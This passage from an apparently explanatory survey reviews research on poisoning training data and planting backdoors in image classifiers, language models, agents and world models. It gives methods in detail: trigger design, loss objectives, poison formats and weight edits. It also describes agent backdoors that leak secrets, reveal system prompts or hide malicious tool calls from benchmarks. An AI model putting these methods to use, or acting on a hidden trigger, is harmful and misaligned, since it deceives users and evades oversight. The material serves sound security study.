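Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent public training set. Most of the rest comes from ordinary websites, and Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections as a way into those. An attacker can post comments on thousands of sites without owning any of them. The comments then have to survive the processing that turns web pages into training data, and Graf and colleagues estimate the chance of this as a product of three probabilities:

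$$\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{comment is extracted}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes filters}} \approx 0.0013$$

The first number comes from about 182,000 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in such datasets. For the other two, Graf and colleagues replaced real comments with poisoned ones in stored copies of the pages instead of posting on live sites. The software that extracts text kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments. The filters for Dolma 3 then let 5.5% of the pages through, removing most for unusual formatting, too little English or low quality. At these rates, an attacker would have to try to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

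The same analysis ruled out advertisements as a route because their text appears only after a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl stores pages without running them.

The 0.13% estimate is probably too high for a real attack, because the first factor counts every page with a comment system, including any that require a login or block automated posts. The estimate is also a share of pages, and the share of text poisoned would be much smaller because the poisoned comments averaged 37.5 words.

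### Measuring poison as a percentage

Whether 250 pages are worth the effort depends on how much poison a large model needs. Earlier studies expressed this amount as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (weights). Each model learned from 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and the attacker wrote 0.1% of them.

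After this first stage, called pretraining, a model can continue a text but is not yet a useful chatbot. Developers therefore post-train it, using example answers and people's preferences between answers. Zhang and colleagues post-trained their poisoned models on clean data to see which attacks would persist. Three still had a measurable effect. One used a trigger to make the model write gibberish, another used a trigger to make it repeat confidential text from its instructions, and the third, which had no trigger, biased it towards certain products or false facts. A fourth attack, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, did not persist. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of prompts, and it persisted even when the attacker wrote only 0.001% of the pretraining data.

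In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, again 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. This attack has no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asks about vaccines. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks.

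Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% was always 100 million tokens. Their experiments therefore could not show whether the percentage or the amount of poisoned data mattered. If attackers always needed a fixed percentage, larger models would be safer, because developers train them on more text and attackers would have to poison more of it.

### The same 250 documents at every size

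Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the training set grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they did separate runs with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

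Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability that a model gives to a typical token, so gibberish has a high perplexity. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

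With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents it failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the successful attack used

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

of the text that the largest model learned from. The table compares this with what an attacker would have needed to supply 0.1% of the tokens, as in most of the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

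| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Kearns and Li's limit on the share of malicious examples covers only the overall error rate, so it does not rule out such an attack. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, the poisoned documents are the model's only evidence about what follows it, and adding clean text does not contradict them. Souly and colleagues add that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset any dilution.

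The researchers also tested another backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its training and continued with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, not the percentage. Putting many poisoned examples in one batch made each less effective, perhaps because the model then took fewer gradient steps on poisoned data.

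### Poisoning a smaller fine-tuning set

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, and some of it comes from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

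They repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. The success rate for the switch to German passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. According to a curve they fitted to these results, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples when the dataset is a hundred times larger.

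Other training choices mattered more. With 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate from 90 to 20. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed eventually reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero. The attack worked best when the poison was spread evenly, as happens when a developer shuffles a dataset.

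### Limits of the 250-document result

Gibberish is easy to teach because the model only has to learn that normal text stops after the trigger, but gibberish is of limited use to most attackers. More useful behaviours may need more examples. In one Pythia test, the model learned to switch to German after about four batches made up entirely of poison, or roughly 4,100 examples. Concentrating the poison this way probably raised that number, so it doesn't directly measure how much harder the task is.

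The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, and these runs don't show whether the number of documents needed stays constant at a hundred times that size. The documents were also much longer than a web comment. If the amount of text matters, and not just the number of documents, an attacker would need 8,400 comments of about 50 tokens each to match their 420,000 tokens. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimate, the attacker would have to try about 6.5 million pages instead of 190,000.

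Further training on clean data also weakens the backdoor. The success rate of the German backdoor in Pythia fell slowly over at least 1,700 more training steps, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues then imitated post-training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English, the opposite of the backdoor behaviour. This brought the success rate to almost zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples cut it to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo. The test favoured the defender, because the new examples targeted the planted behaviour, which a real developer wouldn't know.

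### Whether poison survives post-training

Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an attack in which a backdoor from pretraining survives post-training, though some later papers cite them as showing this. Two studies from 2026 tested whether such backdoors survive, and they found opposite trends in survival as model size increased.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an agent, a language model that carries out tasks on a computer by issuing commands, download a program from the attacker's server and run it. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then put each through three stages of clean post-training. In the more effective version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", the name of an AI company. Such a path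 could occur naturally on the computers of the company under attack, so the attacker would not have to insert the trigger later.

Hu and colleagues gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if the malicious command appeared at least once. By this measure, it succeeded on 13.1% of prompts with the smallest model, 51.9% with the middle one and 92.7% with the largest. The shares of individual attempts that succeeded were 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9%. Both measures rose with model size, but the results varied a great deal between runs. For the middle model, the first measure ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three seeds.

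A second trigger, a string of rare characters, reached only 10.5% in the largest model. Hu and colleagues also tested this trigger with just 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. The malicious command then appeared on 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts. That figure comes from a single run, but it suggests that 250 documents would achieve very little against this kind of agent.

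Graf and colleagues planted a preference instead of a backdoor. Their poison favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and they measured which company's name the model gave a higher probability in a set of answers. Pretraining with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned shifted the preference by 19 to 21 percentage points in all five models, which had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After post-training on clean examples, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of its shift (about 40%) and the largest kept 2.6 points (about 14%).

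The missing trigger may explain part of the difference. Clean post-training data rarely contains the attacker's trigger, so it does little to correct what the model learned about the trigger. A preference with no trigger affects the model's answers to ordinary questions, and clean data contains many of these, so post-training may correct it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the bias that Zhang and colleagues planted also had no trigger, yet it still had a measurable effect after post-training.

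Post-training also affected the two experiments differently. Before post-training, Hu and colleagues' models had not learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor's average success rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, so the clean data helped the backdoor work. Graf and colleagues' models could express a preference from the start.

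How the poison is written may also matter. Hu and colleagues got their best results from documents that stated the malicious rule as a fact, for example in a note about routine software maintenance. In the largest model, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time with these documents, but only 3.2% of the time with sample conversations that acted out the behaviour. Graf and colleagues used questions followed by biased answers, which are closer to the sample conversations.

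The amount of poison cannot explain why their larger models kept less of the preference. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, and the poison was a fixed percentage of those tokens, so the largest model saw 20 times as much poison as the smallest. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same text, so the smallest had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. The trend they found could therefore reflect training length relative to model size, as well as size itself. Separating these explanations would require planting both kinds of poison in the same series of models.

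### Corrupting preference ratings

If an attacker poisons the post-training data, fewer later stages of training can weaken the effect. Developers often pay people to compare pairs of answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, consider a malicious rater who adds a trigger to harmful requests and marks the harmful answer as the better one. The reward model learns to favour harmful answers when the trigger is present, and a chatbot trained with that reward model can learn to comply with any harmful request containing the trigger. Corrupting 0.5% of the ratings was enough to make the reward model much less accurate on such requests. Getting the backdoor into the chatbot took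 about 5%, a large share for one rater on a big project. Souly and colleagues point out that research on this stage has usually reported percentages without varying the amount of clean data, so a fixed number of bad ratings might be enough here too.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. People have since tried to influence what language models learn, but documenting these attempts is much easier than showing that they had an effect.

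In January 2026, an anonymous group that wants to damage AI models launched Poison Fountain. The group asks website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to corrupted text, which includes computer code with subtle errors, according to the technology news site *The Register*. The text would affect a model only if enough of it got past the developers' filters and into a training run, and the number of links or crawler visits can't establish that. Developers can also block a publicized source more easily than comments scattered over thousands of unrelated sites.

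The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated in February 2025 that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites attract few readers and are awkward to use, the project inferred that the operators might intend the articles mainly for the crawlers that collect text for language models.

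Press reports that the network had "infected" Western chatbots originated with a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In March 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, and they repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Some answers linked to Pravda articles, which suggests that those chatbots had found the articles through a web search while answering. This requires no change to their weights.

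In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on four chatbots and got much lower figures. About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites. Most of these references came in response to questions that reliable sources had published little about, so Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to this lack of information rather than successful manipulation of the models. To measure an effect on training, researchers would need to test the models with web search switched off and, ideally, compare them with models trained without the network's articles.

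## How a backdoor is built into a pretrained model

An attacker who poisons someone else's training data depends on what the developer does next. The developer may filter the data, crop the images or train further on clean examples, and each of these steps weakened some of the attacks described so far. An attacker who supplies the finished model controls all these steps and, as Gu and colleagues describe, may add examples, change the learning rate or set the weights by hand. The attacker can also test the backdoor before release and start again if it fails.

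The customer will reject a model that is not accurate enough, and usually also expects a particular network structure. Without this second constraint, the attacker could attach another network that detects the trigger and then overrides the original network's output. In an ordinary network, the same weights have to both perform the intended task and respond to the trigger.

### Balancing the backdoor against the main task

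As explained earlier, the training objective for a backdoored model adds the loss on triggered examples to the loss on clean ones. The attacker can set the balance between them with one number, $\lambda$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta)$$

Each term is an average over its own examples, so an attacker who trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples sets $\lambda$ by choosing the ratio of poisoned to clean. With one poisoned image for every ten clean ones, $\lambda$ is 0.1.

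If the model can always tell triggered inputs from clean ones, it can learn both tasks, and a higher $\lambda$ costs little. The tasks conflict when some clean inputs look triggered. Suppose that a share $c$ of the clean images contains something the model cannot distinguish from the trigger, and that the attacker's label is wrong for these images. The model has to give all the triggered-looking images the same probability $p$ of having the attacker's label. Their contribution to the total loss is

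$$-c\log(1-p) - \lambda\log p, \quad \text{which is smallest at} \quad p = \frac{\lambda}{c+\lambda}$$

If $c$ is 0.01, a $\lambda$ below 0.01 leaves $p$ below one half, so the model predicts the correct label and the backdoor fails. With a higher $\lambda$ the backdoor works, but the model misclassifies the 1% of clean images that contain the trigger. If the trigger never occurs in clean data, $c$ is 0 and the backdoor doesn't cause these errors.

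Real networks also have a limited number of weights to share between the tasks. When Gu and colleagues raised the proportion of triggered images in a training set of handwritten digits, the error rate fell on triggered images and rose on clean ones. The attack already worked when triggered images made up 10% of the set.

### BadNets

These digit experiments come from *BadNets*, the 2017 paper that introduced backdoors as a risk of using models trained by others. Gu and colleagues considered one customer who pays someone to train a model and another who downloads and adapts an existing one. They tested the first case on digits and road signs, and the second only on road signs.

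The digit classifier was a small standard network that was 99.5% accurate when trained on clean data. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the clean images. In the first attack, the pixel made the network classify one chosen digit as another. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 possible pairs. The backdoored networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of the network trained on clean data, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images.

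A second attack made the network classify every triggered digit as the next one up, so the network had to recognise both the digit and the trigger. The backdoor failed on 0.56% of triggered images, and the error rate on clean images was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of a network without the backdoor. In some of the digit attacks, the researchers had to change the learning rate or the batch size to make training work, which a supplier can do but someone who only contributes data cannot.

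For road signs, the researchers used a larger network that finds signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. The backdoored networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs with these triggers as speed limits. The researchers also put a yellow sticky note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

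The drop in clean accuracy depended on the trigger. With the yellow square, the average fell from 90.0% to 89.3%. With the bomb, it fell to 87.1%, and accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked each kind of sign separately might have noticed the drop on speed-limit signs.

In the second case, a customer downloads the American model and adapts it to Swedish signs, which fall into five categories instead of three. The customer keeps the early layers and retrains the last three layers on clean Swedish photographs. For this test, the researchers counted the attack as a success if the trigger lowered the new model's accuracy, regardless of which wrong labels it gave.

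They also tried strengthening the backdoor in the American model before releasing it. They had found three groups of neurons, the individual units of a network, that were active only when the trigger was present. They multiplied the weights feeding into these neurons by a fixed factor, with the following results for the Swedish model:

| American model that the customer started from | Accuracy on clean Swedish signs | Accuracy with the trigger |
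|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, weights × 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Backdoored, weights × 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, weights × 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

Without strengthening, the trigger did much less damage than it had in the American model, though the backdoored model was more accurate than the honest one on clean signs. A factor of 20 brought accuracy with the trigger to 25 points below the honest model's, but also lowered accuracy on clean signs by 4.4 points. Strengthening therefore involves much the same trade-off as raising $\lambda$, but the attacker makes it after training.

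### Retraining a model without its original data

Gu and colleagues had the full training set for their American model. Many developers publish a model's weights but keep its training data private, so someone who wants to alter one of these models has to work without that data.

Continuing a pretrained model's training on other data with the trigger added is not enough to make a backdoor reliable. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) tried this on a published face recognition model, using public photographs of other people. The model gave the attacker's chosen name to 99% of the new photographs with the trigger, but to only 36% of triggered photographs from its original training data. The changes to its weights were too small to override what it had already learned about those people.

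The attack derives both the trigger and the replacement training data from the model itself. The attacker chooses the trigger's shape and position, then picks a middle-layer neuron that responds strongly to that part of the image. A search adjusts the colours inside the shape to make the neuron's output as high as possible. In the face model, this raised one neuron's output from 0 to 107.

To replace the missing data, the attacker starts with an average face and adjusts it until the model classifies it with high confidence as a particular person. The result usually looks nothing like that person, but it works as a training example for them. The attacker repeats this for every person the model can recognise, then adds a copy of each image that contains the trigger and is labelled with the target's name. The attacker then retrains only the layers after the chosen neuron. The images without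 the trigger preserve the model's normal behaviour, and the copies connect the neuron to the target.

Liu and colleagues ran the attack on a laptop against five published models. The table gives the results for four of them.

| Model's task | Clean accuracy lost (percentage points) | Attack success rate on original data | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces | 2.6 | 95.5% | 87 hours |
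| Recognising spoken numbers | 3.0 | 100% | 7 hours |
| Estimating age from a photograph | 0.2 | 100% | 7 hours |
| Judging whether a sentence is positive | 3.5 | 90.8% | 2 hours |

The fifth model steered a car in a driving game. A roadside sign made it leave the road, but without the sign it steered as accurately as before. The paper states that the attack takes less than a day even for a very complex model, but the times it lists for the face model add up to more than three and a half days. Creating the replacement images took most of that time.

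This attack needs no data, but the attacker has less control over the trigger. Gu and colleagues could use any sticker, whereas here the trigger's appearance depends on the model. When Liu and colleagues tried to build a backdoor around an arbitrary logo, it worked only 64% of the time, and the face model's clean accuracy dropped to 65%, at least ten points below the original model's.

### Setting weights by hand

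An attacker can also add a backdoor without retraining the model. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) directly changed the weights of trained image classifiers. Their attacker needs the weights and 50 to 250 images similar to the model's normal inputs. These images can come from the internet.

Many neurons in a trained network contribute so little that switching one off does not lower the network's accuracy. In this method, the attacker looks among them for neurons whose output changes when the trigger is present, and adjusts the weights that feed into those neurons to increase that change. The attacker then strengthens the connections from these neurons to the chosen label. Suppose such a neuron now outputs 0 for a clean image and 5 for a triggered one. A connection with a weight of 4 adds nothing to the label's score for the clean image,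 but adds 20 for the triggered one, which may be enough to give that label the highest score.

Across four image tasks, the backdoors worked at least 96% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most about three percentage points. Planting a backdoor took a few minutes for small networks and about an hour for the most complex one. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded every time with 50 images, while poisoning the training data required at least 1,000. For the CIFAR-10 and face recognition models, however, the researchers also had to adjust the trigger to suit the network, so they could not choose it freely in these attacks either.

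Working by hand lets the attacker prepare for checks the customer might make. Hong and colleagues kept the new weights within the normal range for each layer so they would not stand out, and set some neurons so that later fine-tuning would hardly change them. They believe no defence can stop every such attack, because an attacker who knows the defence can choose weights that get around it. They compare the customer to someone who receives a compiled program and hopes an automatic tool will find any backdoor in it.

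### Editing a single fact

In a language model, an attacker may be able to change one fact and leave the others largely alone. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a published technique for altering what a model states as fact, treats part of the network as a lookup table. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, $W$. If the input $k$ represents a subject, such as the first man on the moon, the output $Wk$ carries what the model associates with that subject. The simplest way to make the layer return a different output $v$ for this subject is

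$$W' = W + \frac{(v-Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. For any input at right angles to $k$, the added part is zero and the output is unchanged. Few real inputs are exactly at right angles to each other, so ROME uses a refined version of the formula that accounts for the inputs the layer usually receives.

Huynh and Hardouin's *PoisonGPT* used ROME to make GPT-J-6B, an open language model, name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The edit required only the model's weights and the statement to be changed. The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language, differed from the original's by 0.1%. This suggests that the edit did no widespread damage, but a test about hateful language would be unlikely to detect a false claim about the moon landing. The edit had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked the question could get the false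 answer. In the terms used here, it caused a chosen error and was not a backdoor.

The pair uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), people downloaded it more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. The download page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but did not mention the false fact. Huynh told Vice that the people who downloaded it probably knew about the manipulation and wanted to study it. There is no evidence that PoisonGPT misled anyone who used it. The demonstration also had a commercial purpose, since Huynh's company, Mithril Security, was promoting a product for proving where a model came from.

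### Backdoors in agents

The attacks on classifiers and on GPT-J-6B produce a wrong answer, which a person may notice before acting on it. An agent's output can include tool calls, which are requests to run a command, send an email or fetch a web page. The software around the model often carries these out without asking anyone, so a backdoor in an agent can cause harm before a person reads the output.

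The user may not have to enter a trigger either. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. A language model tracks the position of each token, so it can learn to behave differently once a text passes a certain length, whatever the text is about. In the paper's basic test, 90 poisoned examples were enough to make a model reliably misclassify long texts.

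Wen and colleagues then applied the idea to an assistant with access to tools. Once an ordinary conversation passed the chosen length, the model could issue a tool call designed to send private parts of it to the attacker. They present this as a proof of concept, not a reliable way to steal data, and note that the attack becomes less direct if a person has to approve each call. Their attacker only contributes fine-tuning data and cannot edit the weights directly. A malicious supplier could add the same examples and also control how the model trains on them.

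Other researchers have put such backdoors into models that an organisation might download. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) fine-tuned an open 8-billion-parameter model to leak a secret from its surroundings whenever it had a tool for running commands. In laboratory tests, the model leaked the secret in all 20 trials in which its instructions prohibited this.

SilentCall, a 2026 attack, uses the date as its trigger. The agent behaves normally until the computer's clock reaches a chosen year. From then on, it adds a malicious tool call to the legitimate one on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, without mentioning it in its reply. A customer who tests such a model before that year will see only normal behaviour unless the test simulates later dates. Standard alignment benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor, but monitoring the agent's tool calls did.

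These backdoors don't seem to depend on one model's weaknesses. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes planting the same backdoor in five open models with one small fine-tune for each, and reports the same outcome in every model it validated. It also discusses triggers that are concepts instead of fixed phrases. These are harder to train because the model has to recognise the concept from many small cues and may learn the wrong ones, but they leave a reviewer no suspicious phrase to search for.

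Researchers built all these agent backdoors as demonstrations. Haryati and Zychlinski describe malicious models found on public hubs, but those worked differently. Their model files contained hidden code that runs when someone loads the file.

### Backdoors in world models

In the agent attacks, the backdoored model itself issues the harmful command. An attacker can also supply a backdoored model that only makes predictions, which a separate program, the controller, uses to choose the harmful action. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with world models, which turn an observation, such as a camera image, into an internal state and predict how each possible action would change it. Some controllers learn a policy by practising in these predicted futures, while others search through possible plans each time they act.

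The attacker controls only the weights of the released world model. The victim provides the controller, the goals and the clean data, and never sees the trigger before deployment. The attacker therefore cannot train the controller to associate the trigger with an action, and has to shape the world model's predictions so that the controller selects that action.

For a controller that learns by practice, Riaño and colleagues trained the world model on the same joint objective, with a backdoor loss in four parts:

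$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}} = B_1 + B_2 + B_3 + B_4$$

The first part, $B_1$, makes the model map any observation containing the trigger to one particular internal state, called the anchor. $B_2$ makes the model predict that the attacker's chosen action will keep the state at the anchor. $B_3$ makes it predict that every other action leads to a bad state, and $B_4$ makes it predict that the bad state is hard to leave.

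Suppose the controller looks 15 steps ahead and gets one point for each step at the anchor and none in the bad state. It then gets 15 points if it keeps repeating the attacker's action and none if it starts with any other action. Because the controller also reaches the anchor in normal use, it learns during clean training to take the attacker's action there. When the trigger later appears, the world model outputs the anchor and the controller takes the attacker's action. Removing any one of the first three parts of the backdoor loss eliminated the attack. The fourth part improved the attack but wasn't necessary for it to work.

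This design may also explain some of the drop in normal performance. The controller can reach the anchor without the trigger, so it may sometimes take the attacker's action when nobody intended it, which would make $c$ in the earlier formula nonzero.

A controller that searches for plans does not learn a policy in advance, so this method does not work on it. Riaño and colleagues instead changed the predicted costs of different plans so that the controller would choose one that begins with the attacker's action.

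They tested the two attacks on several simulated control tasks, using one existing world model for each type of controller. In the strongest settings, the trigger hijacked the controller on every step where it appeared, and the controller returned to normal once the trigger was gone. The poisoned models retained at least about 75% clean-task success and passed the checks on clean data that a victim might run.

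The attacker has to know which type of controller the victim will use, because each attack targets only one. The default trigger was a red patch added to the simulated image, and the researchers did not test whether a printed patch in front of a real camera would work. Many world models are still small enough for a research laboratory to train its own. Riaño and colleagues expect the models to become too large for this, and users would then depend on outside suppliers, as most users of language models already do.

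## What happens to a backdoor when the model is adapted

A hospital that downloads a model usually fine-tunes it on its own X-rays. Training on this clean data changes the weights that hold any backdoor, but does not always remove the backdoor. In *BadNets*, retraining the last three layers weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. In later studies, where the victim retrained every layer, some backdoors disappeared, some survived, and a few worked only after the fine-tuning.

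### Why clean data can leave a backdoor in place

A gradient step changes a weight only if a small change in that weight would alter the loss on the current batch. Take a weight $w_j$ that multiplies an input $x_j$ on its way into a neuron. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_j} = g\,x_j$$

where $g$ is how much the loss would change if the neuron's total input rose slightly. If $x_j$ is zero in every training example, the gradient is zero too, and the weight stays where the attacker left it. A pixel that is black in all clean images and bright in the trigger is an input of this kind, provided the network gives that pixel its own weights.

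A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. When someone fine-tunes the model to classify texts, only the embeddings of words in those texts receive a gradient, so a rare trigger word that never appears in them keeps its embedding.

But this protects only part of the backdoor, because the trigger's signal still has to pass through later layers that clean inputs also use, and fine-tuning changes those layers. If they change enough, the signal may no longer lead to the attacker's label. The clean data doesn't specifically train the model to break that link, so any weakening of the backdoor is a side effect of learning the new task.

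### Preparing for the victim's fine-tuning

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, designed an attack that takes these side effects into account. Let $FT(\theta)$ stand for the weights that result when the victim fine-tunes a model with weights $\theta$, and let $\mathcal{L}_P$ be the loss on triggered texts, which is low when the model gives them the attacker's label. The attacker wants to release the weights that solve

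$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_P(FT(\theta))$$

This is another two-level problem, but here the attacker chooses the starting weights instead of the training data. The attacker doesn't know the victim's settings and may not have the victim's data, so Kurita and colleagues look only at the first step of fine-tuning. With a learning rate of $\eta$ and a clean loss of $\mathcal{L}_{FT}$, that step changes the backdoor loss by approximately

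$$-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_P(\theta)^\top\nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta)$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive and the victim's step strengthens the backdoor. If they oppose each other, it weakens the backdoor. For gradients of (1, 2) and (1, −1), the product is −1, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the backdoor loss by about 0.1. The attack therefore adds a penalty that applies only when the gradients conflict:

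$$\mathcal{L}_P(\theta) + \lambda \max\left(0,\ -\nabla\mathcal{L}_P(\theta)^\top\nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta)\right)$$

The attacker can estimate the clean gradient using a public dataset for a similar task. Kurita and colleagues also replaced the embedding of each trigger word before this training. For a trigger meant to make reviews look positive, they used the average embedding of ten positive words, such as "great". Their triggers were rare letter combinations unlikely to appear in the victim's data.

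In tests of the attack, the victim fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether film reviews were positive. The table shows how often a trigger made the model call a negative review positive. In the "plain" attack, the attacker just trained the model on poisoned data. The "prepared" attack added the penalty and the new embeddings. The harsher fine-tuning used a learning rate two and a half times as high and batches a quarter of the size.

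| Data the attacker used | Plain, usual fine-tuning | Prepared, usual fine-tuning | Plain, harsher fine-tuning | Prepared, harsher fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own dataset | 100% | 100% | 39.5% | 63.1% |
| IMDb film reviews | 14.5% | 100% | 10.3% | 52.8% |
| Yelp business reviews | 100% | 100% | 25.5% | 50.0% |
| Amazon product reviews | 100% | 100% | 14.7% | 55.8% |

In three of the four cases, the plain backdoor survived the usual fine-tuning without any preparation. The preparation mattered more when the fine-tuning was harsher, but even with it the attack lost between a third and a half of its success. The harsher settings also lowered the accuracy of a model without a backdoor from 92.9% to 90.9%, so a customer who used them as a defence would lose accuracy and might still have a backdoor that worked half the time.

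The attack was less effective against spam filters. Even with the victim's own data, the prepared version got only 57.8% of spam messages past the filter. Kurita and colleagues suggest that the signs of spam in these messages are too strong for a few added words to outweigh easily.

### Targeting a class the victim adds later

The attacker in Kurita and colleagues' work knows which label the triggered texts should receive. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes latent backdoors, which target a label that the released model doesn't have yet. The attacker guesses that a victim will add it.

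Suppose a model recognises several chest conditions but not tuberculosis, and an attacker expects hospitals to add it. The attacker collects X-rays of tuberculosis, temporarily trains the model to recognise the disease, and trains it to give any X-ray with the trigger the same internal features as an X-ray of tuberculosis. The attacker then changes the last layer to remove tuberculosis from the model's possible answers. Testing the released model cannot produce the attacker's label because the model no longer has it. When a hospital later adds tuberculosis, the new last layer learns to connect those features with the disease, and the trigger starts to work.

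The backdoor's survival depends on the earlier layers still producing the features that the attacker built in. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2019 paper as showing that the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the victim retrained all the layers.

### How much survives in recent tests

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen and colleagues tested whether a backdoor triggered by the length of a text survives fine-tuning on an unrelated task. They trained a model to reveal its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives it before a conversation, when the input passed a certain length, and then fine-tuned it to sort news articles by topic. The attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, against 91.68% for one without the backdoor, so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor. Other researchers have found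 that some backdoors in language models also survive safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

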